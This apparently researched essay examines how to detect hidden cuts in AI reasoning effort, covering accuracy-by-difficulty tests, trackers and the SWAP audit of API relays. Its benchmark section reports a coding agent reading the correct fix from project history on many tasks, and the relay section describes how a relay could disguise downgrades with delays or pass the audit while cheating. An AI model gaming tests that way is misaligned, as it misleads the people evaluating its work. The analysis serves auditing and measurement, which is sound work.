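A complaint from April 2026 is more convincing because the user compared results as well as times. In another forum discussion, *ChatGPT 5.4 Pro Standard Mode*, a subscriber described asking the model to reconcile a large set of files and write a document with an action plan. One run took about 60 minutes and completed the task. A later run with the same files took about 8 minutes and produced a summary but no document. Another subscriber reported that complex tasks that once took 60 to 90 minutes now took about 10, with shallower reasoning.

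The model would have had to run 7.5 times as fast to do the same work in 8 minutes. The first subscriber had the impression that ChatGPT in general had become at least four times as fast. A fourfold speed-up would cut 60 minutes to 15, which is still almost twice as long as the second run took. Faster generation also wouldn't explain the missing document, so the model very likely did less work on the second run.

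The model may have done less for reasons other than a limit. The subscriber listed a routing problem, a hidden change in effort, trouble with the files, early stopping and normal variation as possible causes. Trouble with the files is a serious possibility, because ChatGPT had been retrieving uploads inconsistently and its searches had brought up unrelated material. A model that can't open half the documents has less to reason about and will finish sooner.

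The subscriber needed several runs on each day to find out whether 8 minutes was typical. Pasting shorter documents directly into the prompt would have avoided the problem of file retrieval. If those runs had also become much shorter while the visible text appeared at the same speed as before, the most likely explanation would be lower effort or early stopping. Shorter runs with faster text would suggest a smaller model.

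## What can accuracy at different levels of difficulty reveal?

Accuracy shows directly whether a model's answers have gotten worse. Response times can only suggest that the model is doing less work, and they also depend on how fast the servers run. A limit on reasoning should lower accuracy more on hard problems, which need many reasoning tokens, than on easy ones, which a model can still solve with few. A difficulty curve plots accuracy against difficulty for one model at one setting. After a cut in reasoning, the curve should stay the same at the easy end and drop at the hard end.

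On abductive reasoning problems, reducing the smaller gpt-oss model's reasoning effort lowered its score by 15 points on the hardest third but did not lower it on the easiest third. The testers had set the effort themselves. Inferring an unannounced limit from this pattern is harder, because other things can also lower scores on hard problems.

### A cap in invented numbers

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model can solve every problem if it reasons for long enough, and fails if a token cap stops it first. The number of tokens it needs follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The median is 1,000 tokens for easy problems, 4,000 for medium ones and 12,000 for hard ones. The spread (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm) is 0.7, so about two-thirds of the problems in each group need between half and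 twice the median. Accuracy is the share of problems that fit under the cap:

accuracy = Φ(ln(cap ÷ median) ÷ 0.7)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations from its middle. For hard problems and a cap of 8,000 tokens, ln(8,000 ÷ 12,000) is −0.41. Dividing by 0.7 gives −0.58, and 28% of the curve lies below that point.

| Problems | Median tokens needed | Accuracy with a cap of 32,000 | Accuracy with a cap of 8,000 |
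|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Medium | 4,000 | about 100% | 84% |
| Hard | 12,000 | 92% | 28% |

An average over all the problems can hide most of a drop in accuracy on the hard ones. If 90% of a test's questions are easy and 10% are hard, a model can go from answering most of the hard questions correctly to failing most of them while its total score falls only from 99% to 93%.

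Real accuracy curves will be less tidy, because a model that runs out of tokens can sometimes guess correctly from partial work, and a model at lower effort learns to use fewer tokens instead of being cut off. Difficulty is also hard to define. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a study of models trained to solve mazes, found that the length of the reasoning depended on how closely a maze resembled the training data, not on how much computation the maze required. It is therefore safer to sort problems by how many tokens the model used before the suspected cut in reasoning than by how hard they look to people.

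### What a weaker model, a bug or lower precision would do

The same invented problems can show how other faults would change the curve.

| Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cap of 32,000) | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Cap cut to 8,000 | 100% | 84% | 28% |
| Bug that ruins one answer in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Lower precision that causes a fatal error every 10,000 tokens on average | 88% | 64% | 32% |
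| Weaker model that needs four times as many tokens | 100% | 84% | 28% |

A random bug is the easiest to recognise, because it lowers accuracy on easy and hard problems about equally. But a bug that affects only long tasks, such as the one that deleted earlier reasoning in Claude Code, could look just like a limit on reasoning.

Lower numerical precision could also hurt accuracy most on hard problems, since their answers are longer and small errors have more chances to ruin them. But to bring accuracy on hard problems down to 32%, these errors would also have to lower it by 12 points on easy problems, which a cap would not affect. It is uncertain whether lower precision has this effect in practice. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measured how often small open models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. The rate was 3.1% both for one model at 4-bit precision and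 for another at 8-bit, in neither case higher than at normal precision. This is some evidence against a build-up of errors, but the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

In the last row of the table, a weaker model that needs four times as many tokens gets exactly the same scores as the original model under a quarter of the cap, because the scores depend only on the ratio of tokens needed to the cap. Accuracy on reasoning problems therefore can't distinguish the two. Token counts or reasoning times can, since the weaker model would use more tokens and the capped model fewer. Factual questions would also help, because a smaller model usually knows less, whereas cutting gpt-oss from high effort to low lowered its general knowledge score by only 4 points.

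### Which problems respond to reasoning?

A problem is useful for this test only if the model solves it with more reasoning and often fails with less. Many problems don't qualify, and which ones do depends on the model. On the easy tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025), more reasoning added at most 3 points to the accuracy of GPT-5 and o3, which was already about 97%. GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose from 52% to 96% on the same tasks. A tester could use these tasks to detect a limit on GPT-5-nano's reasoning but would learn almost nothing about GPT-5's.

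Problems can also be too hard for extra reasoning to help much. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests how carefully models look at images. Running GPT-5.5 at its xhigh reasoning level cost nearly a hundred times as much as running it with no reasoning, and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, a gain of seven items out of 85. The models were failing to find the right evidence in the image, so they had little to reason from.

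Even on suitable problems, how much a cut in reasoning lowers accuracy depends on the starting level. *PointerBench* (2026) tested whether models could point to the right place on a computer screen in 1,500 examples. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.6% with reasoning off, 70.8% at low effort and 72.7% at medium. Switching reasoning off would therefore cause an obvious drop, but moving users from medium to low would lower accuracy by less than 2 points. For the larger Sol model, the gap between low and medium was 0.4 points.

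Some tests are much more sensitive to reduced reasoning. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests whether models can find a particular sequence in a long text. The amount of reasoning required rises steeply as the search gets harder, and every model tested did far worse with little or no reasoning. *Exstill* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where raising the effort value from 25 to 100 lifted average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 7 points for each doubling of tokens, so a careful tester could detect it if a provider halved this model's reasoning.

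Competition mathematics used to be a good test, but the best models now score too close to 100%. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. The model scored 92.7% and 91.3%, respectively. Sonnet 5 uses high effort by default, so both sets of requests should have received the same treatment, and the difference is mainly useful as a measure of noise. Its 95% interval ran from −2.7 to +4.7 points, so this test could not distinguish a real change of a few points from noise.

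Moon also ran GPT-5.4-mini on five problems at low and high effort. High effort cost about four times as much per call, but the model scored four out of five at both settings. Someone who checks a model with a handful of favourite questions could likewise miss a change in effort.

### Models that stop early by themselves

A model can do badly on hard problems, with suspiciously short reasoning, even when no provider has limited it. The best-known evidence is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size where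 accuracy collapsed to almost zero. Most were still well below their output limits.

To an outsider with only the scores and token counts, this would look much like a limit. But it can't have been one in every case, because the Apple team ran the DeepSeek models on local servers and allowed them up to 64,000 tokens.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was at fault. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the solution for only 12 or 13 disks, and the Apple team had tested larger puzzles. The models' accuracy had collapsed well below that limit, which Lawsen attributes to a choice to cut long answers short. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the test marked models wrong for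 not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, but the trials were too few to put much weight on this result.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple accepted part of the criticism and dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, from the later version of the paper. But they point out that in the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th. A wrong move that early means the model made a mistake rather than abbreviated its answer.

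Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for only a few moves at a time. This removed the need for long answers, but the model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, and it used fewer tokens per request once it could no longer solve the puzzle. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a four-person boat but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger puzzle was easier, which is another reason not to judge difficulty by size.

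These are 2025 models, and newer ones can presumably handle larger puzzles. The disagreement hardly matters for detecting limits, because a model that stops early is reasoning less without anyone having restricted it, whether it stops because it can't solve the puzzle or because the answer would be very long.

Newer models sometimes skip reasoning. On one AIME problem, Moon got the same wrong answer five times from Sonnet 5 without specifying an effort setting, and each call cost less than a tenth of a cent. With effort set to high, the model again gave cheap wrong answers, but on one call it worked at length and got the problem right, at about 600 times the cost of the cheap calls. A user who happened to get the long attempt in May and a short one in June could easily conclude that somebody had cut the model's reasoning.

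Token counts help distinguish a cap on reasoning, a lower effort setting, and a model giving up on hard problems. If reasoning is capped, token counts level off at a maximum, as response times do. If the model gives up, it uses fewer reasoning tokens on the hardest problems than on medium ones. A lower effort setting is harder to distinguish from giving up, so the tester needs an earlier curve of accuracy against difficulty for the same model. Low accuracy on the hardest problems isn't evidence of a later cut if it was already low at release. The tester should also exclude problems the model never solved, since its accuracy on them can't fall.

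### When less reasoning helps

Longer reasoning sometimes makes a model worse, in which case a limit could raise its score on hard problems, the reverse of the expected pattern. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what people in a story believe. Longer reasoning hurt performance on the most complex questions and made no significant difference on simpler ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 2 points lower on the *BeyondBench* tasks with more reasoning.

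Comparing long and short answers exaggerates the effect of reasoning length on accuracy. When *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* sorted answers by how long the model had reasoned, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every additional 512 tokens. As with *Medmarks*, this may be because hard problems take longer. *Conserved Verdicts* found that wherever accuracy fell among answers the model had not yet finished, the cause was the changing mix of problems rather than damage from the extra tokens.

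A model's failure on a problem it solved last week is even weaker evidence that its provider has limited its reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 computer-terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. Further runs on another benchmark suggested that such losses happen about as often as chance would predict.

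Coding agents can also make up for lost reasoning by calling the model more often. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with reasoning off and 5.4 times at low effort. A tester who counted only solved tasks would miss these extra calls, which made the runs longer and more expensive.

### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers needed in each period, before and after a suspected cut, is approximately

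*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the accuracy before the cut and *p*₂ the accuracy after it. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Because the difference is squared, detecting a small fall requires a very large sample.

| Fall in accuracy | Where it might occur | Answers per period |
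|---|---|---|
| 72.7% to 70.8% | GPT-5.6 Luna moved from medium to low effort on *PointerBench* | about 8,800 |
| 60% to 55% | A mixed set of problems | about 1,530 |
| 60% to 35% | Well-chosen hard problems | about 60 |
| 92% to 28% | Hard problems in the cap illustration | about 6 (the formula is only rough for so few) |

One person could collect 60 answers from ChatGPT by hand over a weekend, but not 1,530, so choosing the right problems matters far more than using a lot of them.

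The formula assumes independent answers, and whether repeated runs of one problem count as independent depends on what the tester wants to know. To learn whether the product changed on these particular problems, the tester can count every fresh run, and using the same problems in both periods reduces the noise. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. The average is 60%, but the variance is about half what the formula assumes, so the tester needs about half as many answers.

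If the claim is that the product got worse at hard mathematics in general, the number of different problems matters more, because results from a few unusual problems could be mistaken for a trend. Moon therefore treated the 150 calls in each group as 30 problems with five answers each.

### Running the same test for months

Testers need to collect a baseline before they suspect a change, because they can't go back and test an earlier version of the service. To find suitable problems, they can run a few hundred candidates through the API at several effort levels and keep those where accuracy differs most between levels. Some of that difference will be luck, because a problem can look sensitive to effort after one good run and one bad one. Testers should therefore run the chosen problems again and use only the new results as the baseline.

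The trial runs should use the API's effort setting, because asking for a short scratchpad in the prompt may not limit reasoning in the same way. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 reasoning tokens when asked to use 256, and its accuracy was the same at every requested budget.

The problems should also be new and stay private. Before the main experiment, Moon found that Sonnet 5 at low effort solved two AIME 2025 problems with about 10 tokens of output each, too few for any reasoning. The model had probably seen the answers in training. The problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest took 755 and 1,627 tokens. A reasoning limit can't lower a model's score on problems it has memorised, so a public test becomes less sensitive to such limits with each new model.

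After that, testers should keep everything as constant as possible, including the harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared two harnesses on the same coding tasks and found that GPT models did better in OpenAI's own, with a gap of 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. A harness update could easily change scores more than a cut in reasoning effort would. Testers should also spread tests over the day and week, or they will miss a limit that applies only at busy hours.

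An unchanged control helps the tester detect mistakes in the test itself. The tester can download an open-weight model, run it on a private machine with fixed settings and give it the same problems each time. If the control's score also falls, something in the test has changed, perhaps the grading program. If only the commercial product's score falls, the tester can subtract any change in the control's score from the change in the product's. This adds the control's noise to the result, so the test needs about twice as many answers from each. With well-chosen hard problems, that means about 120 per period, which is still practical.

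A cut in reasoning is the leading explanation if accuracy falls on hard problems but holds on easy ones and on questions of fact, and the control's results don't change. These results don't identify the cause by themselves, but shorter reasoning times or lower token counts would make the explanation strong.

### What public trackers have found

MarginLab, which has no ties to the model developers, tests Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real software engineering problems. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best current model. This suits users who want to know how well today's product works, but it makes the cause of a change in accuracy harder to identify, because the harness (the Claude Code software) keeps changing.

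According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in accuracy must exceed 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant over one day (50 tasks), 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). If Claude Code's true accuracy fell by 5 points, a single day's result would cross the daily threshold only about one time in ten. The weekly and four-week thresholds look slightly low, since independent answers at around 55% accuracy would give about 5.2 and 2.6 points.

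Around the end of January 2026, the tracker, which was then testing Opus 4.5, showed a significant drop of about 4% over the past month, according to a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage. If the baseline also rested on about 1,400 answers, the threshold for a significant difference would be 3.7 points, so the drop only just exceeds it. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had fixed a fault in Claude Code's harness, introduced on 26 January and rolled back on 28 January. That fault can't fully explain the drop, because it could have affected at most three of the month's daily tests and would have had to lower each of those scores by 40 points to bring the monthly average down by 4.

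A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark's predecessor, said that 50 tasks once a day was too few and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would give 1,500 answers, almost exactly what the formula requires to detect a fall from 60% to 55% between one day and the next. But MarginLab's developer put the API cost of the existing 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150, so 1,500 answers would cost at least $3,000 a day.

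A cut with known dates provides a better check on the tracker. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for five weeks. In early April, before Anthropic reversed the change, a commenter in the discussion of Ben Vanik's logs noted that the tracker was reporting normal performance. Medium effort may be almost as good as high effort on these tasks. The tracker may also have set the effort itself, or taken its baseline after the cut. In any case, its normal reading did not mean that users were getting as much reasoning as in February.

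In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports results from a second tracker. Claude Code's baseline pass rate was 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, but it recently fell to 52%. OpenAI's Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions. Brown calls the slide real and suggests compression, routing or server load as possible causes, but we can't tell which from a pass rate alone. The 52% is also one day's score. If this tracker also runs 50 tasks a day, a 13-point drop is right at the threshold of statistical significance, and about five of the 95 daily results should cross that threshold by chance. Brown advises readers not to trust a single bad day. Brown also sells access to competing models through a relay, and the article recommends it as protection against this kind of decline.

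Both trackers depend on SWE-Bench Pro, which has flaws. In OpenAI's audit, an automated check flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken. If a model's results on the broken tasks don't depend on its reasoning, a 10-point fall on the sound tasks lowers the overall score by about 7 points. Agents can also cheat on the original version of the benchmark by looking up the correct fix in the project's history. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Blocking this lowered its score at xhigh from 77.3% to 59.1%. Where it isn't blocked, a cut in effort could lower the score partly because the agent looks up fewer answers.

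Neither tracker's published results sort the tasks by difficulty, so they don't show whether accuracy fell mostly on hard problems. A non-exhaustive search of research preprints found no study that inferred a developer's undisclosed limit from how accuracy changes with difficulty. The method seems to be untried on the products people complain about.

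## Can a customer test whether the paid effort was delivered?

To find out whether a service has got worse over time, a customer needs test results from before the change. It is easier to check whether a service reasons more at a higher effort setting, because the customer can compare two settings on the same day. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Liu published a test of this kind, called SWAP, for customers of relays, which can alter the effort setting on the way to the developer and the token counts on the way back. SWAP uses only the answers, not token counts or response times.

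SWAP costs little to run and catches crude tampering. But passing shows only that a relay treats high and low effort differently, and a developer could reduce the reasoning at both settings and still pass.

### Why a relay would change the effort

Customers go to relays for lower prices, easier payment, or models that the developer doesn't sell in their country. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial relays that researchers used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the relays.

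A relay that buys and sells by the token loses revenue when it shortens reasoning. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) argue that changing reasoning effort brings a relay no extra profit under token billing, so they left effort out of IRIS, their test for swapped models. Zhang, Zhang and Liu reply that many relays charge per request or per month, or buy their access at a fixed cost. Such a relay saves money by cutting reasoning.

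Some of the cheapest relays buy access at a fixed cost. According to *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (中国新闻周刊, China News Weekly, 2026), illegal operators register or buy ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in bulk, pool them, and resell them as API access. Another relay's operator said a single account had served dozens of people in a day. Each account has a usage limit, so shorter reasoning would let a relay serve more customers from the same pool. China's Ministry of State Security warned in June 2026 that some relays pass off weaker models as better ones and cut computing power, but the article gives no figures on how many relays cut computing power.

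Token billing creates the opposite incentive, which IRIS's designers overlook. A relay that adds a markup to each token earns more if it runs low-effort requests at high effort. The customer gets a good answer but pays for reasoning they didn't request. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that, on coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. The study calls reasoning effort a credence good, which means that, as with car repairs, buyers can't tell how much they needed even after seeing the result.

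### How the test works

The tester picks the effort level they pay for, such as high, and a lower one as a control, usually low or no reasoning. A program then generates a new problem whose answer it can check. The tester sends the problem to the relay once at each level, in random order. Each request includes a random identifier so that the relay can't reuse a stored answer.

For each model, Zhang, Zhang and Liu looked for a type and size of problem that the model usually solves at high effort and often gets wrong at low effort. Many of the problems are positions in Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing stones from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. In one, the heaps hold 8, 21, 33 and 61 stones. Removing a single stone from any of the three heaps with an odd number of stones wins, but to find that move the model must combine the binary digits of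 all four numbers. A model that doesn't check its work can easily make a mistake.

Suppose the relay secretly changes high effort to low. It then handles both requests the same way, so either answer is equally likely to be the better one. If the relay passes the setting on, the high-effort answer should be better more often than it is worse.

Most statistical tests start from the assumption that nothing is wrong, but SWAP starts from the assumption that the relay is cheating. The relay passes only if its answers are strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. This protects the customer against a false pass, but does much less to protect an honest relay against a false failure.

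### Turning wins into evidence

SWAP measures the evidence as if someone were betting on the paid answer. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fraction *f* of it on each pair. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, while a tie leaves it unchanged. Nobody knows the best *f* in advance, so SWAP averages the result over all values from 0 to 1. With *s* wins in *d* untied pairs, the evidence value is

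*E* = ∫₀¹ (1 + *f*)^*s* (1 − *f*)^(*d* − *s*) d*f*

If the relay treats both requests alike, the bets are fair, and on average the bettor neither gains nor loses money. A bettor making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. SWAP passes a relay as soon as *E* reaches 20, so the risk of passing one that treats the requests alike is at most 5%, even though the tester checks the result after every pair.

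When the paid answer wins every untied pair, the integral simplifies to (2^(*s* + 1) − 1) ÷ (*s* + 1). Six straight wins give 127 ÷ 7 = 18.1, and seven give 255 ÷ 8 = 31.9. A relay therefore needs at least seven wins, and more if the paid answer ever loses:

| Losses | Wins needed to pass | Evidence value at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 31.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 21.3 |

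Zhang, Zhang and Liu nevertheless report that two relays passed with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite after only six pairs, which their own formula doesn't allow. Relay B's low-effort score of 0.11 rules out a misprint for seven. Each request to this model contains three problems, so six pairs give 18 answers at each effort level, and 2 out of 18 rounds to 0.11. Seven pairs would give 21 answers, and no whole number out of 21 rounds to 0.11. The tests apparently did stop after six pairs, so the software must have used a slightly different rule from the published one.

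The mistake has little effect on the verdict for those two relays, because the chance of six straight wins by luck is only 1 in 64. But it means the published formula and threshold don't exactly describe the tests that were run.

### How many pairs to allow

Ties add no evidence, so problems that both levels solve or both fail only add to the cost. The expected number of pairs for an honest relay is roughly

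*N* = ln 20 ÷ (ρ × [θ ln 2θ + (1 − θ) ln 2(1 − θ)])

Here ρ is the share of pairs that aren't tied, and θ is the share of untied pairs that the paid answer wins. If θ falls from 70% to 60%, the test needs about four times as many pairs. SWAP allows three times the expected number of pairs, or 20 if that is more, before reporting that the relay has not passed.

SWAP also estimates what went wrong by averaging all the scores from both effort levels and comparing the average with the midpoint of the two honest scores. If the average is below the midpoint, it reports a downgrade, meaning that the high-effort request got too little reasoning. Otherwise it reports an upgrade, meaning that the low-effort request got too much.

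### A relay built to cheat

Zhang, Zhang and Liu first tried SWAP on their own relay. In some tests the relay forwarded requests unchanged, and in others it replaced the paid effort with low effort, sometimes adding a pause to delay the answer. The developers' APIs accepted every altered request without returning an error or indicating which effort they had used.

SWAP could audit 20 of the 27 models tried. All the honest services passed, and so did 3.7% of the downgraded ones. The number of tests is not given, but 3.7% could be one false pass in 27 tests or two in 54. With so few tests, the true rate could easily be above 5%, so the mathematical bound supports the 5% limit better than this experiment does.

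The pauses worked well as a disguise. With Gemini 3 Flash, high-effort requests took the following times:

| What the relay did | Time to answer |
|---|---|
| Forwarded the request honestly | 34.1 seconds |
| Lowered the effort | 7.6 seconds |
| Lowered the effort and added a delay | 31.6 seconds |

A customer who timed the responses would catch the second relay but probably trust the third, because it replaced the reasoning time in the latency formula with waiting time. None of the services with added delays passed SWAP, but the delays can't have made them easier to catch, because SWAP doesn't use timings. Any difference between their results and those of the services without delays must be due to chance.

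In each test problem, the model has to add up the digits of a very long number. A single test usually takes between a few minutes and 20 minutes. It costs no more than $0.20 for 13 of the 20 models, and about a tenth of a cent for Tencent's Hy4 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 is the most expensive at $3.70. At low effort, Opus 5.5 reasons more as the number gets longer, but beyond a certain length it abruptly reasons much less and gets most answers wrong.

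### Why GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can't be audited

Seven models could not be audited, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both reason as long as a problem requires even at low effort, so high effort rarely improves their answers to problems that a program can grade.

At low effort, GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest version of every problem type in the set. Zhang, Zhang and Liu then tried harder problems about counting permutations, and the model got two-thirds right at both low and high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort correctly added up the digits of a 3,840-digit number after 15,680 reasoning tokens. The two effort levels gave different results only once, on a problem about arranging nine letters under more than ten rules. Low effort got it wrong after about 11,000 tokens, and high effort got it right after about 22,000. Sending a problem like that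 once at each level costs about $1.30. Even if high effort beat low effort seven times in a row, the test would cost about $9, and a realistic test would cost more than $10.

The other five were GLM 5.3 and its Flash version, Step 5 Preview, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, the two levels gave the same result in 29 of 30 pairs.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that a relay that downgrades these models does limited measurable harm, which is fair for puzzles with a single answer. But people also pay for high effort to have contracts reviewed or large programs designed, and SWAP can't reliably grade such work. As models get better at adjusting their own reasoning effort, this kind of audit may work on fewer of them.

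### What happened on seven relays

The field study covered seven commercial relays, labelled A to G, and 89 combinations of relay and model. Of these, 69 passed, 9 failed with signs of a downgrade, and 11 failed with signs of an upgrade. Every relay except A failed at least once. The same model could behave quite differently from one relay to another, as these results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite show:

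| Relay | Score, paid effort | Score, low effort | Seconds, paid effort | Seconds, low effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | 9.2 | 1.3 | Passed |
| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | 14.3 | 1.7 | Passed |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | 9.6 | 7.8 | Upgrade |

Relay C seems to have given nobody any reasoning, while relay G gave it to everyone.

Relay A's perfect record may not be independent evidence. Its scores and times in this table are identical to those listed for the honest channel used to calibrate the test, so A may be that channel. Without A, 49 of 69 combinations passed, or 71% instead of 78%.

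Eleven of the 20 failures are hard to dismiss because at least one of the two scores was more than 40 points from the honest value. On relay G, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2% at the paid effort and 1% at low effort. It normally scores 76% at low effort, so delivering low effort instead of high can't explain the result. The relay must have disabled reasoning, used a much weaker model, or broken the request in some other way. On relay B, Hy4 solved every problem with reasoning supposedly disabled, but it solved none that way on the honest channel.

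Some relays raised low effort to a higher setting, which can be expensive. A single low-effort request cost about five times as much on one of them as on another relay that left the setting alone.

### Why a failure doesn't prove cheating

The other nine failures are less clear. With GPT-6.1 Sol, relay B scored 0.90 at the paid effort and 0.72 at low, and relay F scored 0.90 and 0.70. The honest channel scored 0.95 and 0.67. SWAP reported an upgrade at relay B and a downgrade at relay F, although their averages differed by only 0.01. Both relays may have been honest and failed by chance. The formula for expected pairs gives an average of about 48 pairs for relay F's scores and about 23 for the honest channel's, so a slightly smaller gap between the scores at the two efforts can easily use up the allowance of pairs.

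An honest service can also exceed the limit. Claude Sonnet 5's calibration scores of 0.99 and 0.76 imply about 22 expected pairs, assuming the two answers to each problem are independent, and so a limit of about 66. On 24 October, an honest service needed 104 pairs, so a customer using that limit would have failed it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu count this as a pass, so they must have allowed more pairs that time.

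Some relays also change effort settings for ordinary technical reasons. OpenGateway's *Effort levels* explains that the service silently drops the setting when the model doesn't support it. Both requests then run at the model's default, so the relay fails SWAP even though its operator wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu cite another relay, LLM Gateway, for turning the xhigh and max levels into high. According to LLM Gateway's current *Reasoning* documentation, this happens only with Gemini models from version 3 onwards that have no xhigh level. If one of these models lacks another requested level, the relay uses the next one up. LLM Gateway promises never to lower an effort level in any other case. A customer should therefore read the documentation before treating a failed test as fraud.

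Sometimes even the developer doesn't follow the thinking setting. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's own API to turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5, but the response still contained a thinking block.

### Did the models change between dates?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu suggest that some of the differences come from the developers. They tested three models on the honest channel on 24 October and on 10, 11 and 26 November 2026, and the gap between high and low effort varied, ranging from 0.07 to 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash. They argue that reference scores collected in advance can therefore go out of date, which would be a good reason to test a relay only against itself.

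The evidence for such drift is thin. The largest change was in Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort, which rose from 0.71 over 38 pairs in October to 0.87 over 36 pairs on 11 November. If each request counts as one result, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which is within the usual range of chance. If the three problems in each request were completely independent, it would be about 3 standard errors. The true figure is probably in between, but this was the largest of six possible comparisons for that model, which makes a chance difference of this size more likely.

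For the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, no two low-effort scores differ by more than about 1.2 standard errors. Sonnet 5's gap rose from 0.20 on 10 November to 0.27 the next day, which looks more like noise than a change in the model.

SWAP's stopping rule exaggerates these swings. A test ends as soon as the paid answer has won often enough, so a lucky run ends early with a large gap, while an unlucky one continues and ends with a small gap. Zhang, Zhang and Liu observe that tests generally needed more pairs on dates with smaller gaps, but this would happen even if the model never changed. A test for drift should use the same number of pairs each time, and preferably the same problems.

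If the models did drift, a pass would still be valid, because both requests in a pair go out at nearly the same time. A failure would be harder to interpret. On relay B, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.93 at high effort and 0.92 at low, and SWAP reported an upgrade. An honest service had scored 0.87 at low effort on 11 November, which is not much lower. When the testers compared high effort with minimal, the model got every problem wrong at minimal, as expected, so the relay was not ignoring the effort setting altogether. The testers suspect that the relay replaced low effort with a higher setting, but accept that drift could also explain the result.

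### How a relay could pass and still cheat

The 5% limit on false passes applies only if the relay treats both requests alike. It doesn't cover a relay that gives the paid request somewhat less effort than it should but more than the control. Zhang, Zhang and Liu expect the test to run out of pairs in this case, because a smaller gap takes longer to detect, but this is wrong for some of their models.

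Hy4 solved all its Nim problems with reasoning and none without. Suppose a relay disables reasoning on a random half of the paid requests. The paid answer then wins about half the pairs, and the rest are ties because both answers are wrong. The relay needs only seven wins in the 20 pairs allowed, so it has a 94% chance of passing even though its customers lose half the reasoning they paid for.

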